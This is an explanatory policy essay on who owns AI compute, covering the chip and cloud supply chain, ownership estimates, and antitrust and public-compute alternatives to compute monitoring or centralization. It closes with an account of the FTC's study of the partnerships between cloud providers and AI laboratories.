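# Public Compute and Antitrust Remedies as Alternatives to Monitoring or Centralizing AI Compute

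## Who holds AI compute and what governments might do about it

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. A handful of US technology companies own most of it, and they depend on even fewer firms to make the chips and the chipmaking machines. Governments that worry about advanced AI have three broad options. They can monitor the few owners closely, centralize the most advanced development in one project, or spread usable compute to more hands. Monitoring and centralization take advantage of the concentrated ownership, while spreading compute aims to reduce it.

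### Why AI models need so much compute

Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations, such as multiplications, on numbers with a decimal point. They measure a machine's speed in FLOP per second. A model needs compute for both training and inference. Training, in which the model learns from data, takes an enormous amount of compute before anyone can use the model. Inference, in which the trained model produces answers, costs very little per answer. But popular products answer hundreds of millions of questions, and *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) points out that the total cost of inference can then exceed the cost of training.

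The demand for compute comes from deep learning, the technique behind today's models, which runs huge numbers of similar calculations in parallel. Developers have found that performance improves fairly predictably as they add compute, so they keep adding it. Vipra and Myers West, who wrote their guide for the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the large technology companies, cite estimates that the compute behind AI models doubled about every 21 months before deep learning took hold around 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. They estimate that the final training run of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, cost between $500,000 and $4.6 million. They think GPT-4, released three years later, probably cost more than $100 million overall, including trial runs.

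Those sums now look small. Anthropic, a leading developer of advanced models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The quarterly figure covers far more than one training run, so it isn't directly comparable to the cost of GPT-4, but it gives an idea of what a newcomer to the frontier would have to pay.

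A newcomer can't save money by using ordinary chips, either. Frontier work runs on accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculation. Vipra and Myers West report that a large model would cost at least 33 times as much to build on AI chips made with older production processes as on those made with the leading processes.

### The supply chain, from lithography to laboratory

Making an accelerator requires a lithography machine, which uses light to print the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) reports that ASML expects its planned supply to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, and that it is looking for more capacity beyond the 30 percent increase it had already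 announced for 2028. A government that wants to increase the world's supply of accelerators faces the same limit as a company, no matter who will own them.

Most firms that design advanced chips have no factories and pay a contract manufacturer, or foundry, to make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) held a record 72.5 percent of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung came second with 5.9 percent and China's SMIC third with 5.4 percent (The Tribune, *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). TrendForce counts contract-made chips of every kind, including those in phones and televisions, so the figure is only a rough guide to TSMC's position in accelerators. According to the same report, TSMC's advanced production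 lines are running at full capacity to meet demand for AI servers.

Nvidia leads in AI chip design, and its graphics processing units (GPUs) became the standard accelerator. The research institute Epoch AI estimates how much computing capacity each designer's chips provide. Mreža's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, a Croatian report on that work, attributes more than 60 percent of the total to Nvidia's chips and most of the rest to Google's and Amazon's. Google long kept its accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU), mainly for its own data centres and cloud customers, but now also sells it to other operators.

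Cloud providers buy accelerators by the hundred thousand and rent them out. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26 percent of the market for cloud infrastructure services, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent, or 61 percent together, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). This market, too, is wider than AI, which accounts for about a third of it. Market shares are less settled than at the levels above. Synergy finds that younger companies specialising in AI, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are taking share from many established providers, and that SpaceX, which entered the business in 2026, already has about 3 percent. Synergy's chief analyst doubts that many of the newcomers will find it easy to make a profit, and he expects consolidation.

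The laboratories are at the end of the chain, and the closest thing to a market share among them is the amount of compute each uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates this in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. OpenAI therefore used roughly 28 percent of the five laboratories' total, but the margins of error are wide, and DeepMind may well have used more.

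Some firms work at several levels at once. Google, for example, designs accelerators, rents them out and develops frontier models, though it still depends on outside factories. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, build some of the most capable models on machines that mostly belong to others. Hindustan Times' *The small club of AI giants* (2026) summarises a bulletin by three economists at the Bank for International Settlements, who divide the chain a little differently, into five layers from hardware to consumer applications. They find only a couple of companies present in all five. But the large US-listed firms have broadened steadily since 2000, from a couple of layers to three or more on average, while ASML and TSMC have mostly kept to their specialities.

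### Who owns the machines

Governments and universities used to own most of the large AI machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) classed a machine as private if a company owned it, public if a government or university did, and mixed if ownership was joint or if a private project drew more than a quarter of its funding from a government. The public share of total performance in its dataset fell from about 60 percent in 2019 to about 15 percent in 2025, while the private share rose from under 40 percent to about 80 percent. The real shift may be larger, since companies publish less about their systems than public owners do. However, a public body without its own machine can still rent time on a private one.

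Five companies often called the hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google, the largest owner, has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total. It estimates that all Chinese companies together own just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or any compute they rent abroad.

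These are estimates based on company accounts, analysts' reports and chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes a significant minority of the chips to "Other" customers, whom it does not separate out, and assigns rented compute to the cloud company that owns it rather than the laboratory that uses it. It breaks down ownership by company, not by sector, so the figure to use for the public sector's share is still the estimate of about 15 percent from Pilz and colleagues.

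The difference between owning compute and using it for frontier models matters for policy. If 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world's total, the total is around 20 million, and the five leading laboratories together used about 6 million, or 30 percent. This is a rough estimate that combines two datasets, but it agrees with Epoch AI's judgement that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier laboratories. Much of the rest is used to select advertisements, recommend videos, or serve the cloud providers' other customers. Epoch AI thinks the top laboratories' share could grow a good deal within a few years.

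The world's stock of AI compute has also been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Public owners can therefore add machines every year and still lose share. At that pace, a public cluster that made up 1 percent of the world's AI compute when it opened would make up about 0.3 percent a year later and less than 0.1 percent after two years. Vipra and Myers West noted in 2023 that national programmes were spending hundreds of millions of dollars, while Amazon alone had announced $35 billion for data centres in a single US state.

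### Three policies

Compute monitoring means rules that let an authority see who uses large amounts of compute and for what, without changing who owns it. A government might require laboratories and cloud providers to report very large training runs, or it might keep a register of where advanced chips are. It might also impose a know-your-customer rule, which requires cloud providers to verify who their customers are and report certain uses.

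The standard case that this is feasible comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper by Sastry, Heim and colleagues at OpenAI, several universities and policy institutes. They name four properties that set compute apart from the other ingredients of AI. It is detectable because training a frontier model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity, which is hard to hide. It is excludable because a supplier can withhold a physical chip, whereas anyone with a copy of a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can easily pass it on. It is quantifiable, so a law can set a threshold in FLOP and an inspector can check a report against it. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with very few firms dominating chip design, extreme ultraviolet lithography and fabrication. Governments already make use of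 this concentration. ASML may not sell its most advanced machines to China, as IO+'s *ASML raises revenue forecast amid sustained AI demand* (2026) notes, and restricting that one company cuts off the whole supply.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge limits and risks in using compute to regulate AI. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, and a small specialised model might be dangerous while staying far below any threshold. Reporting rules could also expose personal data and trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from such rules, and they disagree among themselves about which of the measures they describe would be desirable.

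Centralization is the deliberate gathering of frontier AI development into one project or a very small number of projects, with the aim of ending the race between laboratories. Several laboratories now develop frontier models, and each has a commercial reason to release before the others do, even if more testing would be wise. A single project would have no rivals, so its overseers could set the pace and check every frontier model in one place. This goes well beyond today's concentration of compute, because the current owners still compete. Sastry and colleagues include a joint "megaproject" in their list of ways to steer AI through the allocation of compute. They also count the centralization of power among the main risks of governing compute, and whoever controlled the only frontier project would face few outside checks.

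Spreading compute means any policy that puts usable AI compute in more hands, and governments have two instruments for it. One is competition law, called antitrust law in the US, which applies to the compute that companies already own. An authority can block a merger or forbid a practice that shuts rivals out. It can also seek a nondiscrimination obligation, which requires a cloud provider to serve all customers, including its competitors, on comparable terms. The most drastic remedy is structural separation, which forbids one firm to operate at two levels of the supply chain, such as cloud services and model development. AI Now and a number of antitrust scholars favour such action because they regard concentrated ownership of compute as a harm in itself.

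Public provision gives people access to compute that the market does not give them. Public compute is AI compute that a government owns, funds or allocates for purposes other than profit, usually to benefit university researchers and small companies. Sovereign compute is a looser term for compute located in a country and under its legal control. Its owner may be a private company, so a country can gain sovereign compute without gaining any public compute. How much public provision spreads control depends on who supplies the machines. Vipra and Myers West observe that the original plan for a US national research resource would have amounted to one or a few contracts with the large cloud providers, and they doubt that access alone would change the market that produced the concentration.

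The policies conflict over the fourth of Sastry and colleagues' properties, the concentrated supply chain. It makes monitoring practical, but Vipra and Myers West, writing about many of the same companies, call it "profoundly monopolized" and want policy to loosen it. A regulator trying to locate the world's accelerators can now account for about 71 percent of them by asking five companies. If antitrust cases and public programmes succeed, the regulator will have more owners to ask. Detection and measurement should suffer less, since a cluster of ten thousand chips draws as much electricity at a university as at Amazon. Exclusion is more vulnerable, because a buyer refused by one supplier can try another.

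## Why AI Now and antitrust scholars call compute concentration a harm in itself

In the AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI*, Vipra and Myers West argue that the owners of scarce compute decide who can build AI and what kind they build, and that this economic control becomes political power. Several legal scholars and the Open Markets Institute, a US research group that campaigns against monopolies, make similar arguments. These critics would object even to a cloud provider that charged fair prices, because everyone else who wanted to build AI would depend on its goodwill.

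### From scarce chips to political power

Vipra and Myers West begin with the scarcity of chips. When they published their guide in September 2023, Nvidia had a long waiting list for its H100s. Even Microsoft listed GPU supply as a risk in its annual reporting and was reportedly rationing access to its own machines. A seller with a waiting list can choose whom to serve. Some observers thought Nvidia was favouring small cloud firms in which it had invested, such as CoreWeave, over Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were all developing their own chips. TSMC has similar discretion over whose chips it makes first, and it put Apple ahead of other customers during chip shortages, according to the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*.

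However, a waiting list doesn't prove that anyone is abusing a monopoly. A textbook monopolist raises prices by holding back output, but the world's stock of AI compute has more than tripled each year, on average, since 2022. The concern about sellers choosing their customers applies whatever caused the waiting list, though it would be much weaker if supply caught up with demand.

While the shortage lasts, it affects who can build AI. A start-up training its own model usually needs compute credits or some other deal with a large technology company. One that builds on somebody else's model will probably still access it through a large cloud provider. Universities are even further behind. Vipra and Myers West cite a finding that the largest academic model of recent years used only 1 percent as much compute as the largest industry model. They also attribute OpenAI's move away from a purely nonprofit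 structure to its need for money to pay for compute.

Compute also influences which ideas researchers pursue. The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software. For example, researchers largely ignored neural networks for years because the hardware of the time couldn't run them well. Neural networks became popular once powerful chips and huge datasets made them practical. Hooker expects computing to become more specialised, which would make ideas that don't fit the standard machines even more expensive to work on.

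A hardware lottery could also occur in a market with fifty chip designers, so it is not by itself an argument against concentration. But Vipra and Myers West also point to a commercial motive. A company that has spent billions on GPUs gains when the whole field pursues methods that need many of them. Such companies also employ many of the field's researchers. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) cites a count of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which Google came first in 2019 and Stanford a distant second.

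Dependence on a few suppliers also lets one failure affect many users at once. The US Treasury warned in 2023 that an incident at one cloud provider could hit many financial firms simultaneously. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that a cyberattack, a storm or an employee's mistake at one provider could likewise shut down dozens of AI applications, and their owners couldn't easily restart them on another provider's machines, because the systems aren't compatible. Adding more cloud providers would only partly reduce this risk. If they all bought chips made by TSMC, a war over Taiwan would still cut off their supply.

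Narechania and Sitaraman also explain how economic control might become political power. Concentration sends the profits of AI to a few companies and their shareholders, and large companies lobby on taxes and labour law as well as on technology. According to political scientists they cite, the wealthy usually get their way when they and the majority of Americans want different policies. AI could also give companies influence over information, since the owner of a model that millions of people consult can affect which subjects those people hear about. Most of this evidence is about wealth in general, though. The studies of whose preferences prevail came out between 2008 and 2014, so they can't show how much influence comes from owning compute.

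Vipra and Myers West also blame rivalry between cloud providers for hasty releases. A cloud provider that develops models wants to launch them early, because a popular model brings customers to its cloud. Vipra and Myers West think the fault lies in combining the two businesses, and they expect structural separation to remove the incentive. This is the weakest part of their argument, because the haste comes from competition. An independent laboratory also wants to win customers before its rivals do, and more rivals might make releases hastier.

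### What AI Now has added since 2023

At the start of 2023, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Inflection AI looked as if they might disrupt the market. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), AI Now's report on the state of the industry, finds that little had changed two years later. It lists the main players as Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI (backed by Microsoft) and Anthropic (backed by Amazon and Google). It argues that start-ups can't grow or reach customers without the large companies' infrastructure. For example, when the US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it. That example concerns access to users, which suggests that spreading compute more widely would remove only one of several ways start-ups depend on large companies.

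Brennan and colleagues also want the debate to focus less on whether products like ChatGPT are useful and more on whether society benefits from the power of OpenAI and Microsoft. They distrust the belief that bigger models are better, because it suits the companies that own the most compute and data. They argue that the industry uses talk of an arms race with China to win government support and avoid regulation. In their view, the large technology companies will gain from the data-centre boom even if AI disappoints. This last claim is doubtful, at least for the accelerators, which lose value quickly as better ones arrive. A company that bought them to meet demand that never came would take a loss.

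AI Now Institute (2026) published a working draft on the companies behind the US data centre building boom and the tactics they use to influence it, along with a database of developers and private equity firms. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance (ILSR), another US group that opposes monopolies, argues in *Data Centers and the AI Monopoly Race* (2026) that the spending boom has drawn in developers, investors and utilities in ways that reinforce the tech giants' economic power. It describes companies that rely on non-disclosure agreements and private political influence to obtain permits and generous public subsidies. This bears more directly on compute than the general studies of wealth do, though influence over local permits is very different from influence over national AI policy.

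### Two ideas of what antitrust law protects

US courts would struggle with many of these complaints. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust statute, forbids monopolization but doesn't specify which harms count. Since the late 1970s, courts have mostly applied the consumer-welfare standard, which the legal scholar Robert Bork did much to popularize. Under this standard, they consider whether a company's conduct harms consumers, usually through higher prices or lower output. Harm to quality and innovation also counts, but it is harder to measure, so courts tend to focus on price and output.

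The older antimonopoly view treats private power itself as a harm. In 1945, for instance, an appeals court ruled against Alcoa, the dominant US aluminium producer, holding that Congress had wanted to end great concentrations of capital partly because individuals were helpless before them.

Suppose a cloud provider rents accelerators to an independent laboratory but gives its own model developers the newest chips six months earlier. Under the consumer-welfare standard, the laboratory would have to show that AI became more expensive, scarcer or worse for consumers. If the provider's own chatbot was cheap and good, the complaint would probably fail. On the antimonopoly view, the laboratory's dependence on a rival would itself count as a harm.

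The two standards also lead to different readings of the figures on compute. Output has risen enormously, which is roughly the goal under the consumer-welfare standard. But the five largest owners' share also rose, to 71 percent, and an antimonopoly scholar would call that a change for the worse.

Narechania and Sitaraman take the antimonopoly side. They cover the usual complaints about prices and unfair treatment, but they give separate attention to national security, economic inequality and democracy. They also show how the Supreme Court has narrowed three doctrines that might otherwise help in a case about AI:

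- Predatory pricing means selling below cost to drive out a rival and raising prices afterwards. A plaintiff now has to show that the company was likely to recover its losses, which is hard to do before the rival has gone.
- A price squeeze occurs when a company charges its rivals a high wholesale price for something they need while selling its own product cheaply to the public. Rival internet providers brought such a claim against AT&T, and the Court rejected it in 2009 because AT&T had no duty to sell to them in the first place.
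- The essential-facilities doctrine requires a monopolist to share a facility that its competitors need and can't reproduce. Narechania and Sitaraman think that cloud infrastructure could qualify. However, the Court has never adopted the doctrine, and in 2004 it warned that forced sharing might discourage investment.

The Court's warning matters for compute because its supply depends on investment of hundreds of billions of dollars a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Narechania and Sitaraman respond that dominance discourages investment too. Venture capitalists avoid what they call "kill zones", markets in which a dominant platform would probably crush a newcomer. But the research Narechania and Sitaraman cite for this is an economic model of technology platforms in general, so it doesn't show which effect would be larger for AI compute.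 They prefer rules that apply in advance, like those for utilities, because lawsuits are slow and deal with one company at a time.

The Open Markets Institute also looks beyond prices. Its 2023 report *AI in the Public Interest*, by Lynn, von Thun and Montoya, presents AI as a "monopoly threat". *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (von Thun and Hanley, 2024) sets out a plan for using competition policy to keep AI open, and its survey of the market begins with computing power. The institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* describes harms including surveillance, damage to journalism and corporate capture of public infrastructure, none of which would be reflected in the price of a chatbot.

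This broader view is harder for courts to apply. They can measure prices and output, at least roughly, but there is no agreed measure of how much private power is too much. Two judges who both accepted the antimonopoly view could reach opposite conclusions about the same 71 percent figure.

### Why monitoring and centralization do not satisfy them

If private control of compute is the harm, compute monitoring leaves it in place, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft would still decide who could rent their machines. Vipra and Myers West were uneasy about such proposals in 2023. They mention a call by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to sell chips only to companies that could show they were using AI safely and ethically. Suleyman was then running Inflection AI, which Vipra and Myers West list among the companies that already had H100s.

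Another fear is that safety rules will protect established companies. Vipra and Korinek, who want strict safety standards for leading models, share it. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so a large company can bear it more easily than a small one. Vipra and Korinek note that OpenAI's researchers had suggested restricting the use of large amounts of compute, and they argue that such rules would favour established companies whatever the intention. A high reporting threshold would spare small companies, but it would do less for a new laboratory trying to reach the frontier.

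AI Now also disputes some of the dangers that monitoring is meant to address. In November 2026, the institute highlighted a press article in which its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguished real concerns about AI safety from what the institute calls "unsubstantiated extinction claims". This disagreement matters because people who think advanced AI could kill everyone may accept a lot of private power in exchange for better oversight, a trade in which doubters will see much less benefit.

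Centralization is worse from the antimonopoly point of view because a single frontier project would need control of most of the advanced compute, and everyone else would depend on the people who ran it. Narechania and Sitaraman object to a few dominant companies, and their objections apply even more strongly to one. For example, they warn that if only one company could supply a medical model during a pandemic, an error in that model could be catastrophic because nothing could replace it. A government project would, at least in principle, answer to voters instead of shareholders, but it would still be a single supplier.

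Antimonopoly scholars' objections to compute concentration are compatible with support for oversight. Vipra and Myers West argue that separating cloud services from model development would clarify which company is responsible for a model's safety. Narechania and Sitaraman think regulators need to understand the supply chain to decide whom to regulate.

### Natural monopoly at the frontier

Even if concentration is harmful, adding more firms might make AI needlessly expensive. This would happen if AI were a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm could serve the whole market more cheaply than several could. Vipra and Korinek, whose paper shares an author with AI Now's guide and came out the same month, find that the market for frontier models tends strongly toward natural monopoly.

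The main reason is that training costs a great deal while each additional answer costs very little. Suppose, for illustration, that training a model costs $1 billion and that producing the trillion answers users want costs a tenth of a cent each, or another $1 billion. One company could supply them all for $2 billion. Two companies that each trained an equally good model would spend $3 billion between them, so the average answer would cost 50 percent more.

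A single company's cost advantage shrinks as usage grows. With ten trillion answers, one company would spend $11 billion, while two would together spend $12 billion, or 9 percent more. The argument is therefore strongest when training accounts for most of the cost, and weaker for heavily used products. Vipra and Korinek themselves think the market may be large enough for more than one leading producer.

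Vipra and Korinek name other forces that favour large developers. One model can write code and plan holidays, so its developer can spread the cost over many products. Early leaders get data from their users, and experienced researchers are scarce. They expect intense competition behind the frontier, where older chips and more common skills are enough.

Vipra and Korinek conclude that regulators should keep the market contestable, meaning that a newcomer could realistically enter it, rather than try to choose the number of companies. They think regulators may also need to treat the leading developers like public utilities, with standards for price, quality, safety and equal access. They would break companies up only as a last resort. They also warn that competitors may neglect safety to keep up, and that a monopolist's profits may fund faster development of dangerous capabilities.

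This argument is about models and applies less well to the cloud. Any number of people can use copies of the same model as long as someone supplies the machines, but an accelerator busy with one customer's work isn't available for another's. Large cloud providers do have lower costs, but the expense of training a model can't explain why three of them hold 61 percent of the market. The argument fits chipmaking better, and no antitrust remedy could easily create a second TSMC. Vipra and Myers West put the cost of a new fabrication plant at more than $20 billion. They report that fabrication costs were growing by 11 percent a year and the semiconductor market by only 7 percent, and they suggest that even a natural monopoly might eventually be unable to recover its costs.

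Antimonopoly scholars accept much of this. Narechania has argued elsewhere that machine learning has features of a natural monopoly, and he and Sitaraman draw on the law of railways and telephone networks, which often imposed duties on a dominant company instead of trying to create competitors. They also hesitate to separate chip design from cloud services, because close integration might produce better machines. So they are closer to Vipra and Korinek than readers might expect from the word "antimonopoly". Both pairs want to impose duties on dominant firms and limit how far those firms can extend their power into neighbouring markets.

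### Rivalry between models

By 2026 the market for models looked competitive. The lead changed hands often, prices for a given level of performance had fallen, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by months. Vipra and Korinek called OpenAI the clear market leader in mid-2023, but by the end of 2025 it used only about 28 percent of the five leading laboratories' compute. Sitaraman writes in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised large American companies in early 2025 by matching or exceeding their performance with a fraction of the resources.

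The laboratories' finances also suggest fierce competition. Brennan and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI had lost $5 billion and that Anthropic had burned through $5.6 billion. They took this as a sign of a bubble, but competition could also explain it, since a company with a secure monopoly has no need to sell at a loss. A company hoping to gain a monopoly might still do so. Vipra and Korinek noted in 2023 that several developers were giving their chatbots away, apparently to win market share.

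AI Now replies that laboratories can compete fiercely while they all depend on the same few suppliers. After DeepSeek's release, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient. *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025), a chapter of AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, argues that this would suit Microsoft, because efficient models would ease its spending on data centres and customers would still come to its cloud. The chapter also argues that frontier work remains extremely compute-intensive, and notes that many people believe DeepSeek trained its model partly on the output of OpenAI's o1. If so, DeepSeek's success shows that a small company can cheaply follow the frontier, which is easier than advancing it.

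Narechania and Sitaraman make a similar point about open-weight models. Anyone can download one, but a company offering it to millions of people still needs many chips and may well have to rent them from a dominant cloud provider. Some licences also restrict rivals. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, requires Meta's approval for any application with more than 700 million users.

Both readings fit the evidence so far. Competition between models shows that the owners of compute haven't shut rivals out, but they may still be able to. Better evidence on profits would help distinguish the two readings. If competition extends to compute, the rental price of accelerators should fall along with the price of models, and cloud providers' margins should shrink. If the owners of compute hold the power, the laboratories will keep cutting their prices while the cloud providers and chip designers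 keep the profits. Narechania and Sitaraman cite a margin of about 30 percent for Amazon's cloud business, but the figure dates from 2021, before the current boom, so it can't settle the question.

If AI Now is right, we should also see hardly any laboratories reach the frontier without a large cloud company as their owner, investor or main supplier. Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, is an exception because it built its own huge data centres, but very few founders could afford to do the same. A series of successful entrants with ordinary funding and freely chosen suppliers would be much stronger evidence against AI Now's argument.

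The most direct test of whether concentrated compute harms competition would be how cloud providers treat competing laboratories when chips are short. The case that it does would be considerably weaker if Google kept serving Anthropic on the same terms as its own DeepMind throughout a severe shortage, and stronger if a laboratory lost capacity or had to pay more after its model overtook its supplier's. This test may come soon if the laboratories' share of compute grows as fast as Epoch AI thinks it could. But outsiders may struggle to judge the result, because the contracts between laboratories and cloud providers are mostly confidential.

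## How cloud companies and AI laboratories are tied together, and what the FTC found

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US agency that enforces competition and consumer-protection law, has read some of those confidential contracts. In January 2024 it ordered five companies to hand over the agreements behind three partnerships between cloud providers and laboratories. A year later its staff published a report with as much detail as they were allowed to disclose. The report describes the deals as they stood in late 2024, and Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten theirs at least twice since then.

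### The 6(b) study

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Commission require a company to answer written questions about its business, its conduct and its relations with other companies, even if the Commission doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. The Commission has used this power for decades to learn how industries work.

The FTC's commissioners voted 3 to 0 to approve the AI study. The agency ordered Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to respond within 45 days. It asked for the agreements on Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic, and the reasons for them. It also asked how much influence each cloud provider had over its partner's product launches, prices and staffing, and requested the companies' own analyses of how the deals would affect competition.

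The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) uses information the companies sent until September 2024 and public information up to January 2025, when staff published the report. It makes no finding that any company acted illegally. It also does not define an antitrust market, which is usually an early step in judging whether a company has market power. Apart from public information, staff took evidence only from the five companies, so rival laboratories and smaller cloud providers had no chance to describe how the deals affected them.

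Confidentiality rules required the FTC to protect trade secrets, so staff often attribute a contract term to "at least one partnership" without naming it. A term in one contract may be missing from the other two.

### What the cloud providers received

Large technology companies used to acquire this kind of expertise by buying whole firms. Google reportedly paid more than $500 million for the laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Amazon paid a reported $370 million in 2015 for Annapurna Labs, which now designs its AI chips. The partnerships kept OpenAI and Anthropic separate but gave their investors some of the benefits of ownership.

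The FTC staff collected these sums from press reports and company statements:

| Partnership | Reported investment | Cloud spending the laboratory reportedly promised |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions", with no exact figure |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

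**Equity and revenue.** Each cloud provider stood to profit if its partner succeeded. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft was entitled to a share of OpenAI's profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion. According to press reports, all three providers also took a share of their partners' revenue, including revenue from the laboratories' own application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other companies' software use their models. A provider could therefore earn money even when a customer bought directly from the laboratory. In internal documents, some companies treated an eventual takeover of the laboratory as a possibility, though others were less receptive.

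**Consultation.** At least one partnership let the cloud provider's executives advise the laboratory, and at least one required advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. FTC staff found that providers differed in how far they used such rights, so the contracts alone don't show how much influence a provider had.

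**Exclusivity and parity.** OpenAI agreed in 2019 to use Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider, and the companies reaffirmed this in 2023. A parity clause is less restrictive because it lets a laboratory do business elsewhere, but it limits the laboratory's freedom to offer anyone else something better. At least one contract effectively required the laboratory to keep the models on its partner's cloud equal to those on its own API, so the laboratory couldn't release a new model to its direct customers first or attract them with a much better version.

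One cloud provider said it sought parity in launch dates, features, prices, marketing and the commission paid to salespeople. These parity clauses are almost the reverse of a nondiscrimination obligation, because they restrict the customer to benefit its supplier.

### Circular spending

In all three partnerships, the laboratory promised to spend a large part of the investment on its investor's cloud. FTC staff call this circular spending. It can make an investment cost the cloud company much less than the announced amount suggests.

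Suppose a provider invests $4 billion in a laboratory, which then spends all of it on the provider's cloud. If serving the laboratory costs the provider 60 percent of the price, the provider gets its $4 billion back and spends $2.4 billion on the service, so its equity stake has a net cost of $2.4 billion. A pension fund with no cloud business would have to pay the full $4 billion for the same stake.

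The saving depends on what the provider would otherwise have done with the machines. If other customers would have rented them for $4 billion, the provider gives up $1.6 billion in profit. Adding that to the $2.4 billion outlay brings the true cost of the stake back to $4 billion. Circular spending is therefore most attractive to a provider with spare capacity, or one that can build more machines without turning other customers away.

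One cloud provider said publicly that separate teams had decided on its investment and negotiated the spending commitment, but FTC staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw investments and spending commitments as linked. One provider listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another noted in its documents that its risk was low, because if the laboratory ran out of money, the provider could use the machines itself or rent them to others. That protection would be weakest in a general AI slump, when many other customers would also be cutting back.

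The revenue is real, since the laboratory uses the machines. But some of the provider's cloud sales are paid for with money the provider itself supplied, so they are weaker evidence of independent demand than ordinary sales are.

### Discounts, technology and engineers

The laboratories also got discounts on compute, some of them significantly larger than certain discounts the cloud providers advertised. Advertised discounts can themselves be large. Google publicly offered about 56 percent off some GPU-based services in the US for a three-year commitment. But FTC staff didn't study the discounts other big customers negotiated in private, so they couldn't tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic got better prices than an unrelated customer of the same size. A regulator would need to know this to enforce a nondiscrimination obligation.

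Microsoft went beyond discounts and built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI. In 2020, Microsoft claimed it was one of the five most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputers in the world.

In return, several partnerships let the cloud providers use some of the laboratories' models, training methods or source code, and in certain cases test or sell products based on them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, compute and data to carry on the work alone.

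The providers had different plans for this access. One described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models were competitive, which would eventually add a competitor to the market for models. At another, executives agreed that it made little sense to pay for a partner's models and also develop their own, a plan that would remove a competitor from that market.

Engineers carried much of the knowledge between companies. At least one partnership allowed employees to join teams at the other company and spend most of their time there. One company called these embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology and intellectual property. The providers' engineers also helped the laboratories fix technical problems and prevent server failures.

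The companies also worked together on chips. Anthropic, for instance, helped Amazon's Annapurna Labs develop future versions of Trainium, Amazon's accelerator. Such work gives the provider expert feedback and the laboratory chips that suit its models. One provider also wanted to ensure that a major laboratory wasn't training its models only on a competitor's chips.

Data also moved between the partners. One provider could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. Another planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. At least one laboratory sought training data from its provider's products.

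### Why the laboratories signed

The best argument for the partnerships is that OpenAI and Anthropic might not have reached the frontier without them. One of the five companies wrote in an internal document that only a few developers could advance beyond the best models of the time, and that partnerships with cloud providers were an important way to get enough compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each. He expected the cost to reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Few investors could provide that much money, and even fewer could also provide the machines.

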